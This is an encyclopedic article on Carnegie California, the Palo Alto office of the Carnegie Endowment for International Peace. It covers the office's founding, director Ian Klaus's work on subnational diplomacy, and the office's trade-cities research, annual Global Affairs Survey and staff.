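# Carnegie California: its founding, its mandate and Ian Klaus's leadership

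## How the office was founded, 2021 to 2023

Carnegie California is the West Coast office and research program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a nonpartisan foreign policy think tank based in Washington. The Endowment promised the office in September 2021 and opened it in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, in June 2023. Its founding director is Ian Klaus, a former State Department adviser on cities.

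The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie set up the Endowment in 1910 with $10 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). He wanted it to prevent conflict between nations, which he called the "foulest blot upon our civilization." More than 150 scholars in twenty countries work for it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). They publish research, host officials and support unofficial talks between countries on bad terms. They speak for themselves, since the Endowment takes no institutional positions on policy. When it promised the California office, the Endowment had six centers, all in national capitals: Washington, Moscow, Beirut, Beijing, Brussels and New Delhi. The Russian government ordered the Moscow center to close in April 2022, and the Endowment planned a successor in Berlin, also a capital. The California office, in Palo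 Alto, departed from that pattern.

The departure has to do with subnational diplomacy, a term that recurs in almost everything the Endowment has written about the office. It means the dealings that governments below the national level, such as those of states, provinces, counties and cities, have with foreign governments, international bodies and one another across borders. The US Constitution leaves treaties to the federal government, but states and cities can do a good deal of international business without one. California's official for this is Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis, who is also the state's representative for international affairs and trade, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Go West* (2023), the page for the office's launch event.

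### The promise to "reopen" an office

On September 16, 2021, the Endowment named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, known as Tino, as its next president, starting on November 1. Cuéllar was then a justice of the Supreme Court of California. He lived in Northern California, had taught at Stanford for more than two decades, and had directed its institute for international studies. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that his departure would give Governor Gavin Newsom a second appointment to the court (*California Supreme Court Justice Cuéllar Leaving for Think Tank*, 2021).

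The Carnegie Endowment (2021) said near the end of its announcement that one of Cuéllar's first initiatives would be "to reopen a West Coast office, in Silicon Valley," so the founding is sometimes dated to 2021. But the announcement gave no address, director or opening date, and the office opened 21 months later.

The Endowment had already run an office in Silicon Valley a few years earlier. That office's first director was Charlotte Stanton, a Stanford-trained researcher who worked on the international effects of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Charlotte Stanton*. She was also a fellow in the Technology and International Affairs Program, the Endowment's research group on AI, cyber threats and other new technologies.

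No public document gives the dates of that first office, but two sources help narrow them down. The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017) announced in July of that year that Katherine Charlet would be the technology program's first director. In November 2018 the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, awarded the Endowment $2 million over two years for its work on cyber policy. The foundation's grant record, *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, mentions the Endowment's "new office in Silicon Valley", which was to help it engage different communities there. This record is the only evidence from outside the Endowment. It is also the best clue to the date, because an office that a funder called new in November 2018 had probably opened that year or the year before.

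The closing is harder to date. Stanton was still writing for the Endowment on May 15, 2019, when *Joining the Partnership on AI* (Stanton, 2019) explained why the Endowment was joining that coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups. By September 2021 there was an office to reopen, so the first one had presumably closed between those dates. The *Annual Report 2020* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020) lists no California office among the Endowment's six centers, but this is weak evidence that the office had closed, because the 2018 report also left Silicon Valley off its list while mentioning elsewhere that Charlet worked closely with a team there. The reason for the closure is unknown. The pandemic began during this period, but nothing on record links it to the closure.

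The old office under Stanton was an outpost of the technology program and focused on AI. Carnegie California would be a program in its own right. It would cover technology among several other subjects, and one of its main subjects would be California itself as a political and diplomatic actor.

### From the promise to the opening

The project was mostly out of public view at first. Cuéllar's first letter as president, in the Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), covered climate, AI, the Global South and the reform of American institutions, but did not mention the California office. According to the Pacific Council's invitation, *California in a Changing World* (2022), he was due to speak at a lunch in March 2022 on California's role in a changing world, with technology, climate and democracy as its themes. The office's mandate later included all three subjects.

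The Carnegie Endowment's report for 2022 listed "an office in California's Silicon Valley" among three streams of work it had created that year, and called it Carnegie California. Scholars affiliated with the office were already studying the governance of AI, climate links between California and Asia, and the role of diaspora communities in the state's politics. Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry, had hosted one of its first events, on the climate ties between California and China. The founding could therefore also be dated to 2022, if an office is founded when people begin to work under a common name. At that stage Carnegie California seems to have been a name for a group of scholars whom the Endowment already employed. Sheehan, for example, also worked on Asian technology for its Asia Program.

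Klaus came next, probably in the winter of 2022–23, though the Carnegie Endowment has published no date for his appointment. An earlier version of his Endowment biography described his "most recent" project as a summary of climate science for city officials, which he and his colleagues had presented at COP27, the United Nations climate conference of November 2022. The biography is weak evidence, since such pages often lag behind events. The Endowment's *New Director Spotlight* (2023) introduced him to readers on March 6, 2023. The Endowment's *Ian Klaus* lists senior adviser for global cities at the State Department among his earlier posts.

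In early June 2023, Klaus's team held two workshops on the questions for a planned survey of Californians' views on world affairs and invited comments from advisers in state and local government, universities and civil society, according to a later account by Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues. The survey began in July, after the office launched.

### The launch in June 2023

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced the Palo Alto office in a press release on June 20, 2023, and posted the same text on its website, dated June 21. The launch event was held on June 22, in San Francisco and online. Kounalakis and Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary of the US Treasury, gave remarks. The other featured speakers were Victoria Salinas, who led work on disaster resilience at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama, and Cuéllar. They discussed climate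 change at a time of geopolitical upheaval, what other places could learn from California about resilience, and the shifting global order.

Although the office was meant to reach people outside Washington, the Endowment drew a fair part of its opening program from there. Two of the guests, Adeyemo and Salinas, were federal officials, though Salinas had been chief resilience officer of the city of Oakland. Adeyemo had appeared with Cuéllar and the Endowment's board chair, Penny Pritzker, at an online event on the cybersecurity workforce in October 2021, just before Cuéllar took over.

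Three months later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Introducing Carnegie California* (2023) called June the "official launch", which fits with the quieter start in 2022. Almost everything known about the opening comes from the Endowment, and there is no independent press account to compare with its release. There is also no public record of what the office cost to set up or who paid for it.

Cuéllar gave the main reason for the office in that release (Carnegie Endowment, 2023): "our mission depends on engaging with key decisionmakers beyond our nation's capital." He named democracy, technology and climate as the subjects. Pritzker, a former US secretary of commerce, said she was honored to support the office in the coming years as the Endowment took on increasingly complex problems, but it is unclear whether she meant financial support. Klaus argued that "what happens in California matters to the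 world" and that what happens in the world matters to California.

The fuller argument had appeared in March, when the Carnegie Endowment introduced Klaus. It concerned both size and influence. California's economy would rank fourth in the world if the state were a country, and more than a third of its workforce was born outside the United States. Products from the state change how people and governments elsewhere behave. Cities, working together, have won a hearing in the G7, the G20 and the UN climate talks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate change, had concluded that the world could not hold warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius without subnational governments, communities and industry.

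Another claim concerned California as a site for research. "Washington" is used to mean the federal government and "Hollywood" the film business, but California, on this account, stands for no single institution or industry, so local communities and governments have "an equal seat" there alongside business. The equal seat is more hope than description, since an industry that can move national economies does not deal with a county government on equal terms. The same essay was franker in observing that most people had, until recently, assumed that California's technology and entertainment industries advanced both American interests and democratic values, and that this consensus "appears to have broken to pieces." The loss of that consensus is a better reason to have a think tank in California than the size of the state's economy.

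### What distance from Washington gains and costs

It is hard to dispute that people outside Washington make decisions of world importance about technology, and other organizations had already acted on the same belief. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meetings in Davos, opened a technology policy center in San Francisco in 2016 and planned to have 50 to 60 staff there by the end of 2017. Its head, Murat Sonmez, told Fortune in *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016) that many rules predated the internet and that "Policy-makers don't know what to do." The European Union also has a San Francisco office, led by its senior envoy for digital affairs, Gerard de Graaf, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024).

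The EU regulates these companies, so it has an obvious use for someone nearby. A think tank has no rules to enforce, but being close lets it meet engineers, executives and university researchers regularly, and learn what a company is about to do before the company's lobbyists explain it in Washington. Hewlett had much the same expectation when it gave the Endowment a grant for its cyber work in 2018.

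Palo Alto is a less obvious choice for the other half of the mandate, the study of subnational diplomacy. An office for that work could well have gone to Los Angeles or to Sacramento, the state capital, some two hours away by car. The Endowment chose a town in the middle of the technology industry and next to Stanford, where the Endowment's new president had spent most of his career. It has never given his ties to Stanford as a reason, but they very likely played some part.

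The Endowment's own list of achievements for 2022 shows the disadvantages of working away from Washington. Australia's foreign minister and the US national security adviser both spoke at its events that year, and it had just finished renovating a Washington conference center with a main room for up to 200 people. The House committee on the January 6 attack on the Capitol interviewed one of the Endowment's scholars, Rachel Kleinfeld, several times. Senior officials routinely pass through Washington, but few have the same reason to be in Palo Alto. The federal government also makes some of the decisions that matter most to Silicon Valley. Cuéllar's letter in the same report mentioned the new restrictions on selling semiconductors to China, which no state or city could have imposed or lifted.

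Distance from Washington is not always a handicap, even for work aimed at Congress. Frederic Wehrey, another Endowment scholar, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee by remote link from Libya in 2022, and being there was presumably part of why he was worth hearing. The same could be true of someone who knows the AI companies at first hand. The Endowment also kept its Washington headquarters, so a branch can miss the daily business of the capital without the harm this would do to a think tank with a single office.

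A harder objection is that the Endowment could hear from people outside Washington without an office there. Under Cuéllar's predecessor, William Burns, it ran a bipartisan task force on whether US foreign policy served the American middle class. The group worked with Ohio State University on a detailed study of Ohio, and Burns wrote in the 2020 report that the project had drawn on two years of fieldwork in states "well beyond the Washington beltway." That project needed only visits and a local partner. A permanent office makes more sense where the subject changes from month to month, as AI does, or where useful sources will only speak frankly to someone they know. The advantage is smaller for a study of state climate policy.

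Carnegie California's scholars in Palo Alto are far from Washington, but they live among the people whose technology companies they study. They may come to share those people's assumptions, much as scholars in Washington can come to share those of the officials they hope to advise. Facebook supported the Carnegie Endowment even before Carnegie California gave it an office nearby, contributing between $1 million and $2 million in the year to June 2021 for a project on countering influence operations, according to the Endowment's published donor list. That gift does not show who funds the California office.

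## Ian Klaus's work on cities and diplomacy

Klaus came to Palo Alto as a historian and former government adviser who specialized in cities rather than technology. He studied at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and earned a doctorate in international history at Harvard, according to the Carnegie Endowment. After a fellowship at Harvard's Kennedy School, he joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state on strategy. No public biography gives the dates of his time there, but he worked on the Arab Spring, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, so at least part of it was probably in the early 2010s. The Habitat III organizers listed Iraq, Jordan and public diplomacy among his other subjects.

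He then became senior adviser for global cities, a post he held by September 2016. He dealt with dozens of foreign ministries and development agencies and managed the department's own policy work on urbanization. The operation was probably small. Klaus (2022) recalled in *Subnational Diplomacy Evolves* that the department once had a special representative for intergovernmental affairs, with an office and staff, and that this arrangement "gave way to" a senior adviser.

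Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, lists Klaus as a visiting fellow for 2016–17. He then advised C40, a network of large cities that work together on climate change, and later became a senior fellow at the Chicago Council, a foreign policy think tank. He had probably joined the Council by early 2020 and was still there in April 2022, less than a year before the Endowment introduced him as director of Carnegie California.

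### Habitat III

Habitat III was the third United Nations Conference on Housing and Sustainable Urban Development, which is held every twenty years. More than 30,000 people attended it in Quito, Ecuador, in October 2016, according to *Taking on Pressing Challenges with the New Urban Agenda at Habitat III*, from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The participating governments had to agree on the New Urban Agenda, a statement (not a treaty) of how cities should grow and who should help them do it.

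Klaus was the deputy US negotiator, and several people ranked above him. Housing Secretary Julián Castro led the delegation to Quito and Ambassador Nancy Stetson was its deputy head, according to the U.S. State Department's *Ambassador Stetson Travel to Quito, Ecuador* (2016). In *Remarks by Secretary Julián Castro* (2016), Castro named Secretary of State John Kerry as his committee co-chair.

Diplomats did the hardest bargaining in New York, a month before the Quito conference. The final round began on September 7, the day the London Design Biennale opened. In *Designers and diplomats must work more closely together*, Klaus used the overlap to argue that the two professions, both concerned with the future of cities, should start attending each other's meetings. The New York talks ran a day over. Negotiators reached a deal that Saturday night after 38 hours without a break, according to the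 reporter Greg Scruggs, cited in *Finally, a Breakthrough for the New Urban Agenda* (Brasuell, 2016). There is no public account of what Klaus said or won in those sessions. The week before Quito, he joined a press call from Medellín, Colombia, and thanked the Ford Foundation for helping to advance the conference, so his job evidently included maintaining relationships with allies outside government.

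Habitat III adopted the New Urban Agenda and recommended that the UN General Assembly endorse it, according to the United Nations. In December the American delegation told the UN's agency for cities that the text would help guide "all stakeholders" toward sustainable urbanization, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Remarks for 12/1/2016 UN-Habitat Committee of Permanent Representatives Meeting* (2016). Klaus later returned to the word "stakeholders," observing that the agenda was explicitly about cities yet kept referring to the many other groups that operate in them, which left local governments as one party among many. Habitat III was the last major UN conference of the Obama administration, and from 2017 to 2020, in Klaus's account, the State Department "largely ignored" its cities portfolio.

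### The Urban 20 and the Summary for Urban Policymakers

The Urban 20 is a group of large cities that sends joint recommendations to the G20, a forum of the world's biggest economies. The Urban 7 does the same for the G7. Klaus was diplomatic adviser to the Urban 20 before he joined the Chicago Council. The Endowment says he "helped lead the development" of both groups, though no outside account of his role has surfaced.

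It is not quite clear from Klaus's own publications who started the groups. The March 2023 essay with which the Carnegie Endowment introduced him credited cities, which had "turned themselves into global voices" on climate change. But in *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves* (2025), an article for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, Marissa Jordan, the program manager at Carnegie California, and Klaus wrote that the G20 and the G7 created the groups. The difference matters because cities that forced their way in have more power than cities that governments invited. Either way, the cities can only make recommendations. The clearest result that Jordan and Klaus mention is a roundtable on local climate action that the G7 set up under Japan's presidency in 2023. Its summary report noted that local climate efforts need national support.

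The reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, run to thousands of pages, and few city officials have the time or training to read them. In 2018, a group of IPCC authors worked with city officials and city networks on a short version of one report, on 1.5 degrees of warming. The Summary for Urban Policymakers, a much larger project, came later. Klaus co-led it and edited the series, in which he and his colleagues cut more than 8,000 pages to about eighty for officials in cities, provinces and national governments.

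All six IPCC co-chairs took part in the Summary's launch at COP27, according to an older Carnegie Endowment biography, which is a good sign that the scientists accepted the condensed version. The biography's description of the report as "unique for the IPCC" is generous given the 2018 precedent. The IPCC later convened experts in Riga to plan a special report on cities, so interest in the subject has lasted, but there is no record that the Summary contributed to that decision or led a city government to change a plan.

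### From arenas to actors

In his 2022 essay, written at the Chicago Council, Klaus used official documents to argue that American foreign policymakers had come to see cities as actors rather than "arenas". In its first large strategic review, published in 2010, the State Department briefly mentioned urbanization as a possible cause of conflict. It wanted more diplomats outside capital cities because of the people who lived there, not because of anything a city government might do. In the 2015 review, with the Paris climate talks approaching, the department named mayors and governors among those American diplomats had to engage to find climate solutions.

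Klaus found the same shift in the long-range forecasts of the National Intelligence Council. The 2012 edition treated urbanization as a force behind population change. The 2021 edition predicted that networks of local governments would act on climate and migration, sometimes ahead of national governments. Klaus disclosed in a note that he had been a consultant on the 2021 edition, so it is less independent evidence than the reviews.

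In Klaus's view, cities had joined companies, charities and social movements in "a crowded field of partners" but had not gained the standing of governments. He thought this made sense, since mayors themselves say they need broad coalitions to change a city. But it reduces mayors' leverage, because the UN still treats them as stakeholders alongside companies and charities, even though many mayors are elected.

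Cities and states cannot sign treaties or send troops, so it is fair to ask whether what they do is diplomacy. Klaus accepts the legal point. The 2023 essay on California conceded that subnational diplomacy by definition implies "a greater sovereign" above it. In 2022 he argued that the lack of sovereignty had not held city diplomacy back and "may even have prompted" its growth. He did not explain how, but one possibility is that a mayor can discuss ports or bus fleets with a foreign counterpart without committing the nation to anything, which makes the conversation easier to start. Growth in city diplomacy does not show that cities have power, however. They may be holding many more international meetings than they did in 2010 without those meetings changing very much.

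### *The Belt and Road City*

Klaus wrote *The Belt and Road City* (Curtis and Klaus, 2024) with Simon Curtis, who teaches international relations at the University of Surrey. They argue that China is using the Belt and Road Initiative, the overseas infrastructure program that Xi Jinping announced in 2013, to reshape the international order, partly by changing what cities look like and how they connect.

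As the Wilson Center's *Book Review* describes the argument, individual pieces of infrastructure change a city, corridors then link cities across borders, and enough corridors tie whole economies and societies together in ways that challenge the Western-led system. The cases include Gwadar in Pakistan, Djibouti in East Africa and Kashgar in western China. Curtis (2021) had sketched the idea earlier, writing that such cities had "yet to find their form" but would probably combine cross-border economic corridors with surveillance technology. The contrast is with "global cities" such as London and New York, which grew rich on open markets under American leadership.

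In the book, Curtis and Klaus call the initiative the first modern case in which a great power explicitly tied the building of such corridors to its geopolitical strategy. The claim depends on the word "modern", since European empires also built railways for strategic reasons. The Wilson Center's reviewer called the book a "powerful analysis" but asked what would become of the Belt and Road city now that Chinese investment abroad was slowing. That is a good question, because the book's theory depends so heavily on construction. Ports and railways last for decades after the lending stops, but an unfinished corridor will not reorder anything. Sidaway (2025), of the National University of Singapore, reviewed the book for *The China Quarterly*, so it has drawn attention from specialists on China as well as from Washington.

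The book is slightly at odds with the 2022 essay, in which cities had changed from arenas into actors. In the Belt and Road Initiative, the main actor is the Chinese state, and many of the cities are places where it builds.

### The return of the state

Klaus and Curtis took up that tension in December 2024 in *Will Major Cities Continue to Shape Global Economic Governance?*, starting from the history of how governments have treated markets. After the Second World War, Western governments kept markets subordinate to social aims such as housing and social security. From the 1970s, they privatized industries and relaxed controls on the movement of capital. Firms clustered in a few big cities took over much of the role of deciding where investment went, and money and skilled workers followed. In their account, the power of global cities was largely an unplanned result of choices that national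 governments made, with American power behind them.

National governments can therefore undo the global city. Klaus and Curtis draw on the social theorist Karl Polanyi, who argued that periods of free markets provoke a backlash in which societies try to bring the market back under control. They think another backlash has begun. The financial crisis of 2008, the pandemic, climate change and the rise of China all weakened the old arrangement, and both Beijing and the Biden administration responded with heavy state investment. A "Belt and Road City" may be emerging to play the same role in a Chinese-led order that the global city played in the American one. Klaus and Curtis leave open which order will prevail and whether the global city will survive.

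This is a more serious objection to subnational diplomacy than the one about treaties, and Klaus makes it himself. If cities rose because states stepped back, their gains are not secure. Curtis had warned in 2021 that some states disliked the independence of cities and might restrict it; he hoped they would form partnerships with cities instead. The argument is stronger on economics than on diplomacy, because a mayor can go on running a climate network after the banks have lost influence.

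Cities also depend on national governments in more ordinary ways. Manzer (2026), a political scientist at the University of Montreal, wrote a policy brief for PLATFORMA, a Brussels group that works on cooperation between local governments. In it, Manzer wrote that a promising project abroad can stall for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a regional government not knowing who in the partner country has the authority to act. Embassies can often solve this problem, and Manzer thinks their help is most valuable when it is routine and does not depend on individual officials.

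### The end of the State Department's unit

Secretary of State Antony Blinken created the Subnational Diplomacy Unit in October 2022 under Nina Hachigian, the first U.S. special representative for city and state diplomacy. The unit lasted a little over two years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Two-Year Anniversary of the Subnational Diplomacy Unit* (2024), it "informed, assisted and empowered" roughly 5,000 local officials in its first two years, a figure that measures contact more than results. Its work ranged from disrupting fentanyl supply chains to briefing mayors before their dealings with foreign governments, according to O'Neill's *City Power in Global Affairs* (2025), a report for the Institute for Global Affairs.

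In February 2024, Fernández de Losada wrote in *Subnational Diplomacy in the United States* that it remained to be seen how the strategy would develop, especially with Donald Trump "on the horizon." The Trump administration eliminated the unit in 2025, as O'Neill reported that September.

Jordan and Klaus treat the closure as one of several losses. They mention the "former" unit in the same passage as the second American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and elsewhere discuss the end of USAID, the foreign aid agency. They credit the unit with strengthening trade and alliances, but do not examine how well it worked or why it was so easy to abolish. They suggest that national recognition of cities as diplomatic players may have peaked in the 2020s.

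They answer that cities can maintain relationships while national policy changes. They quote Jon Temin and Max Bouchet, who argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2024 that governors and mayors cannot replace leadership from Washington but can maintain some of the country's engagement "across political cycles." Their best evidence comes from Kyle Jaros and Sara Newland, who studied how American cities deal with China. Some local officials continued their engagement more quietly when the politics looked bad but the economic case was strong. Los Angeles, for example, kept its agreements with Shanghai and Guangzhou on cleaner shipping.

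The same study also shows the limits of this work. City leaders who wanted Chinese investment urged the federal government to issue more tourist visas because they could not issue any themselves. Cities also cannot lower tariffs or rejoin the Paris agreement. Jordan and Klaus acknowledge that the administration has threatened to cut federal funds to cities that refuse to help with deportations. They reply that the federal government needs cities too, and point to Abilene, Texas, the first site of the Stargate data center project. But Abilene's mayor welcomed the project, so the example does not show what happens when a city refuses. They are more candid about residents' support. Surveys that Klaus co-wrote found that many residents know little about such work or do not back it, and he and Jordan propose involving residents earlier, when cities set their priorities and choose partners.

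Hachigian went further in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), arguing that where relations between national governments are frozen, local contacts can be the most active ties the United States has with a country. Mayors also most need advice when dealing with those countries. In July 2022 American counterintelligence officials warned local leaders that foreign governments might try to exploit their independence from Washington, a risk that Jordan and Klaus hardly discuss. Without the unit, cities have less help but more of the freedom they asked for. In a 2022 survey of cities that O'Neill cites, only 20 percent thought national governments should have a say in their international work.

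Nonprofits have taken on some of the training. In July 2025, for instance, Meridian International Center published *Global Engagement, Local Benefits* (2025), a toolkit for city and state leaders. In September, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to establish an Office of Subnational Diplomacy by law. This would make the office harder for a president to abolish. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5323* (2025), the office would help local governments attract foreign investment and resist foreign interference, and it would report to the under secretary for economic affairs. An earlier bill from Lieu had put it under political affairs, which Klaus described in 2022 as the department's most powerful branch and the one closest to its core diplomatic work. The new bill went to committee on the day Lieu introduced it, and BillTrack50's *US HR5323* (2025)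 lists no later step.

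## What the office studies, who works there and how it fits into the Endowment

In the summer of 2026, the Endowment removed the word "subnational" from the sentence it uses to describe Carnegie California, about a year after the State Department's Subnational Diplomacy Unit stopped work. The Endowment had already rewritten that sentence once, and the three versions are the closest thing the office has to a public mandate.

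When Carnegie California launched in June 2023, the Carnegie Endowment listed its topics as technology governance, transpacific relationships, and the importance of "subnational regions" for climate change, migration and democracy. By the end of 2024, the Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) listed only technology, "subnational affairs" and trans-Pacific relationships. *Subnational Affairs*, the Endowment's web page for its subnational research, still used the same wording on May 30, 2026. By August 22, *Tech in Context*, the matching page for technology, had the current list of technology, democracy and trans-Pacific relationships.

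The office's research changed less than the wording of its mandate. In 2024 the office was already helping the state of California design a deliberative democracy program, in which residents learn about a public question, discuss it and give government their views. "Democratic Innovation" was in the office's website menu by January 2026, months before democracy returned to the mandate. Under that heading, the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California* still describes a focus on "state and local jurisdictions" and includes migration and climate. The office used to treat cities and states as a subject in their own right, but they are now mainly the places where it studies democracy. Climate has lost even more prominence. Cuéllar named it as one of three reasons for opening the office, but it now comes last in a list under a subheading.

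The trans-Pacific heading is the loosest of the three. It is meant to cover the West Coast's exchanges with Asia, Oceania and Latin America in trade, education, culture, infrastructure and migration, but the Endowment also files under it an essay on the purpose of immigration law, the article by Klaus and Simon Curtis on the future of global cities, and a paper on trade that describes Californian delegations to Kenya, Nigeria and the Netherlands.

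### The trade cities paper

In *California's Global Trade Cities* (2026), Wyatt Frank of Meridian International Center in Washington and Marissa Jordan, the office's program manager, study how nine of the state's cities look for foreign customers and investors. They argue that city governments matter more to American trade than Washington recognizes and deserve more help. Their earlier paper, *California's Global Cities* (2024), covered the same nine cities and dealt with local institutions that are global themselves or belong to international networks.

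Frank and Jordan cite the size of the urban economy as part of their evidence. California's main metropolitan areas exported more than $141 billion of the state's $183 billion in goods in 2024. But companies do the exporting, and most would presumably continue if no mayor ever led a trade mission. The ports are better evidence because city governments run those of Los Angeles, Long Beach and Oakland. Frank and Jordan say these three handle roughly 45 percent of the country's containerized trade by sea. Elsewhere they say all eleven of California's major ports handle about 40 percent of containerized imports and 30 percent of exports. Three of the ports cannot have a larger share than all eleven, so the figures must rest on different measures. The paper also counts more than 350,000 Bay Area jobs as related to "international trade, transportation, and utilities," although the federal category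 of trade, transportation and utilities includes ordinary shops.

The trade missions are more relevant to the argument. Since 2019, a governor or lieutenant governor has led two missions abroad, while California's cities have sent nearly twenty missions to seventeen countries. San Diego's 2022 trip to the Netherlands has the most visible results. Mayor Todd Gloria took 29 business executives, and city officials met with the airline KLM, which began flying directly between San Diego and Amsterdam in May 2025. A Dutch applied research organization also chose San Diego for its first North American office. The city says it helped secure a state grant for jobs at the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, but this is harder to check.

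Fresno's case is weaker. In 2022 it signed a nonbinding memorandum with Guadalajara, Mexico, and the follow-up has been informal. Less than two years after the signing, Alaska Airlines became the "first domestic airline" to fly between the two cities, which Frank and Jordan take as a sign of growing demand after the agreement. If foreign airlines were already flying the route, as the phrase suggests, the demand may be older than the memorandum. It is too early to judge the results of a 2025 delegation to Kenya and Nigeria that included a Los Angeles deputy mayor. Kenya promised to set up a hospitality house at the 2028 Olympics, and Los Angeles asked Nigeria to open a consulate.

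Most of the people Frank and Jordan thank for their help run or used to run such programs, and none of the cities has published its trade strategy online, so outsiders have little to check the accounts against. Carnegie California also takes part in the work it studies. It worked with Los Angeles on the city's Africa trade and investment strategy in 2024, and with San Diego and Riverside it runs a quarterly forum for the international affairs staff of California's thirteen largest cities. These ties give the office access that a university researcher would want, but they also make it unlikely to report that a partner city's trade missions wasted money.

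The paper's most useful point may be that the Commerce Department publishes exports by metropolitan area but not foreign investment. The State Department's unit was the first federal agency to give cities fact sheets on foreign investment, and these ended when the unit closed. Frank and Jordan want the Bureau of Economic Analysis to build a public database, which would help cities choose where to send missions and let others test whether the missions work. Their larger requests include a Commerce Department office for urban trade and training for embassy staff in how to support visiting mayors.

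Their own account of the tariffs shows how little a city can do against national policy. In May 2025 the number of ships docking at the Los Angeles and Long Beach port complex fell by 44 percent, and by midyear thousands of inland warehouse and logistics workers had lost their jobs. Cargo volumes had steadied by early 2026.

### The Global Affairs Survey

The office has surveyed Californians about world affairs every year since 2023. Klaus and Jordan have worked on all three rounds with Mark Baldassare, a longtime pollster at the Public Policy Institute of California. For the first, *2023 Carnegie California Global Affairs Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2023), the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,542 people in English or Spanish between July 20 and August 15, 2023. It kept the 1,500 adults who best matched a model of the adult population by gender, age, race and education,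 then weighted their answers to correct the remaining differences, including in how people had voted for president. The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for any differences between people who join a polling company's panel and people who don't.

Seventy-nine percent of Californians said diplomacy and international development were essential to American security and prosperity (combining the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount"). Klaus and his colleagues compared this with a national poll in which 60 percent wanted the United States to take an active part in world affairs, but the two questions are too different for the gap to mean much. Support for American leadership depended on the issue. Fifty-eight percent of Californians wanted the country to lead in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but only 29 percent wanted it to lead the response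 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The survey team described Californians as "westward-looking," though the evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests. Thirty-one percent named Asia as the most important region for American security and 28 percent named Europe, a difference that could be due to chance in a survey of this size. The gap was slightly wider on prosperity, at 35 percent to 30. The contrast with Americans as a whole, who had put Europe first on security, is more persuasive. Eighty-one percent of Californians considered relations with China important, and 45 percent thought they were in poor shape. Forty-three percent wanted to strengthen militaries in the region as a check on China, 18 percent opposed it, and about a quarter were unsure. In relations with Mexico and the rest of Latin America, Californians cared most about economic issues.

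The results on subnational diplomacy itself were the awkward ones for the office. Half of Californians thought states and cities should play an active role in addressing global challenges, and a quarter disagreed. Support was lower when the question was about a role in "the international affairs of the United States." For state officials, 38 percent were in favor and 33 percent against, and for local officials, 26 percent were in favor and 46 percent against. People seem to like local action on global problems much more than local involvement in foreign policy. Only 11 percent, though, thought the federal government should discourage such work. Klaus and colleagues concluded that Californians would prefer to have the matter decided close to home, a generous reading given that nearly half wanted local officials to have no role at all.

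The advisers who commented on the questions included Los Angeles's deputy mayor for international affairs, the head of San Francisco's trade office and Sacramento's chief representative in China. The survey team made the final decisions about the questions.

The second round came out in October 2024. According to CalChamber's *Survey*, a notice from the state's chamber of commerce, eight in ten respondents thought international and domestic affairs were interconnected, up from seven in ten in 2023. The rise is probably real. Misinformation was the most widely cited major threat, followed by cyberattacks and climate change. Climate change had come first the year before, but only two points ahead of misinformation. Frank and Jordan note that a majority also worried about how trade tensions would affect the ports.

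They also report that support for subnational diplomacy has "steadily increased since 2023," and that more people in the 2025 survey favored local leaders dealing with foreign leaders. Many residents are still unsure. Part of the increase may be a reaction to Washington. In 2023, 64 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans wanted states and cities to take an active role in global problems, and California's Democrats had more reason to want this once Donald Trump was back in office. If so, some of the support could fade under a president they prefer.

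### Prism

The Endowment scheduled Prism, a conference on West Coast ideas and American power, for October 14 and 15, 2026, at a hotel in Ojai, northwest of Los Angeles. The Carnegie Endowment's *Prism* (2026) sets out three founding ideas: good policy ideas and movements can begin outside Washington and other national capitals; state and local actors will help develop and carry out new policies; and good policy can shape the future if it is rooted in facts and has "good storytelling and branding" behind it.

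The first two restate the office's original case in a milder form, and few people would dispute them. The third is more unusual for a research institute, but it suits a state with a film industry. The office's own surveys also support it, because if a large share of residents cannot say whether local diplomacy is worthwhile, more research papers are unlikely to persuade them.

The program also shows how the office's interests have moved. The 2023 launch event was about California's influence and its connections to the wider world, and the discussion included climate change. The announced themes for Ojai, which did not include climate, were the state of American power, California's part in shaping it, and what this means for the state's democracy, economy and global connections, with attention to AI, public deliberation and storytelling. The sessions were to be "public conversations," but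 people had to apply to attend.

### The scholars and the staff

At the launch, the Endowment named six experts besides Klaus. By November 2026, the program's list had grown to fifteen people, including Klaus and three of the original six.

| Position in November 2026 | People | Named at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Director and program manager | Ian Klaus, Marissa Jordan | Klaus |
| Nonresident scholars | Mark Baldassare, Liliana Gamboa, Rachel George, Kate Gordon, Scott Kohler, Cecilia Hyunjung Mo, Hiroshi Motomura, Rob Reich, Micah Weinberg | Baldassare, Mo |
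| Visiting scholar | Alejandro Mayorkas | None |
| Staff from elsewhere in the Endowment | Dan Baer, Frances Brown, Kenji Kushida | Kushida |
| No longer listed | Kiran Jain, Didi Kuo, Nancy Kwak | All three |

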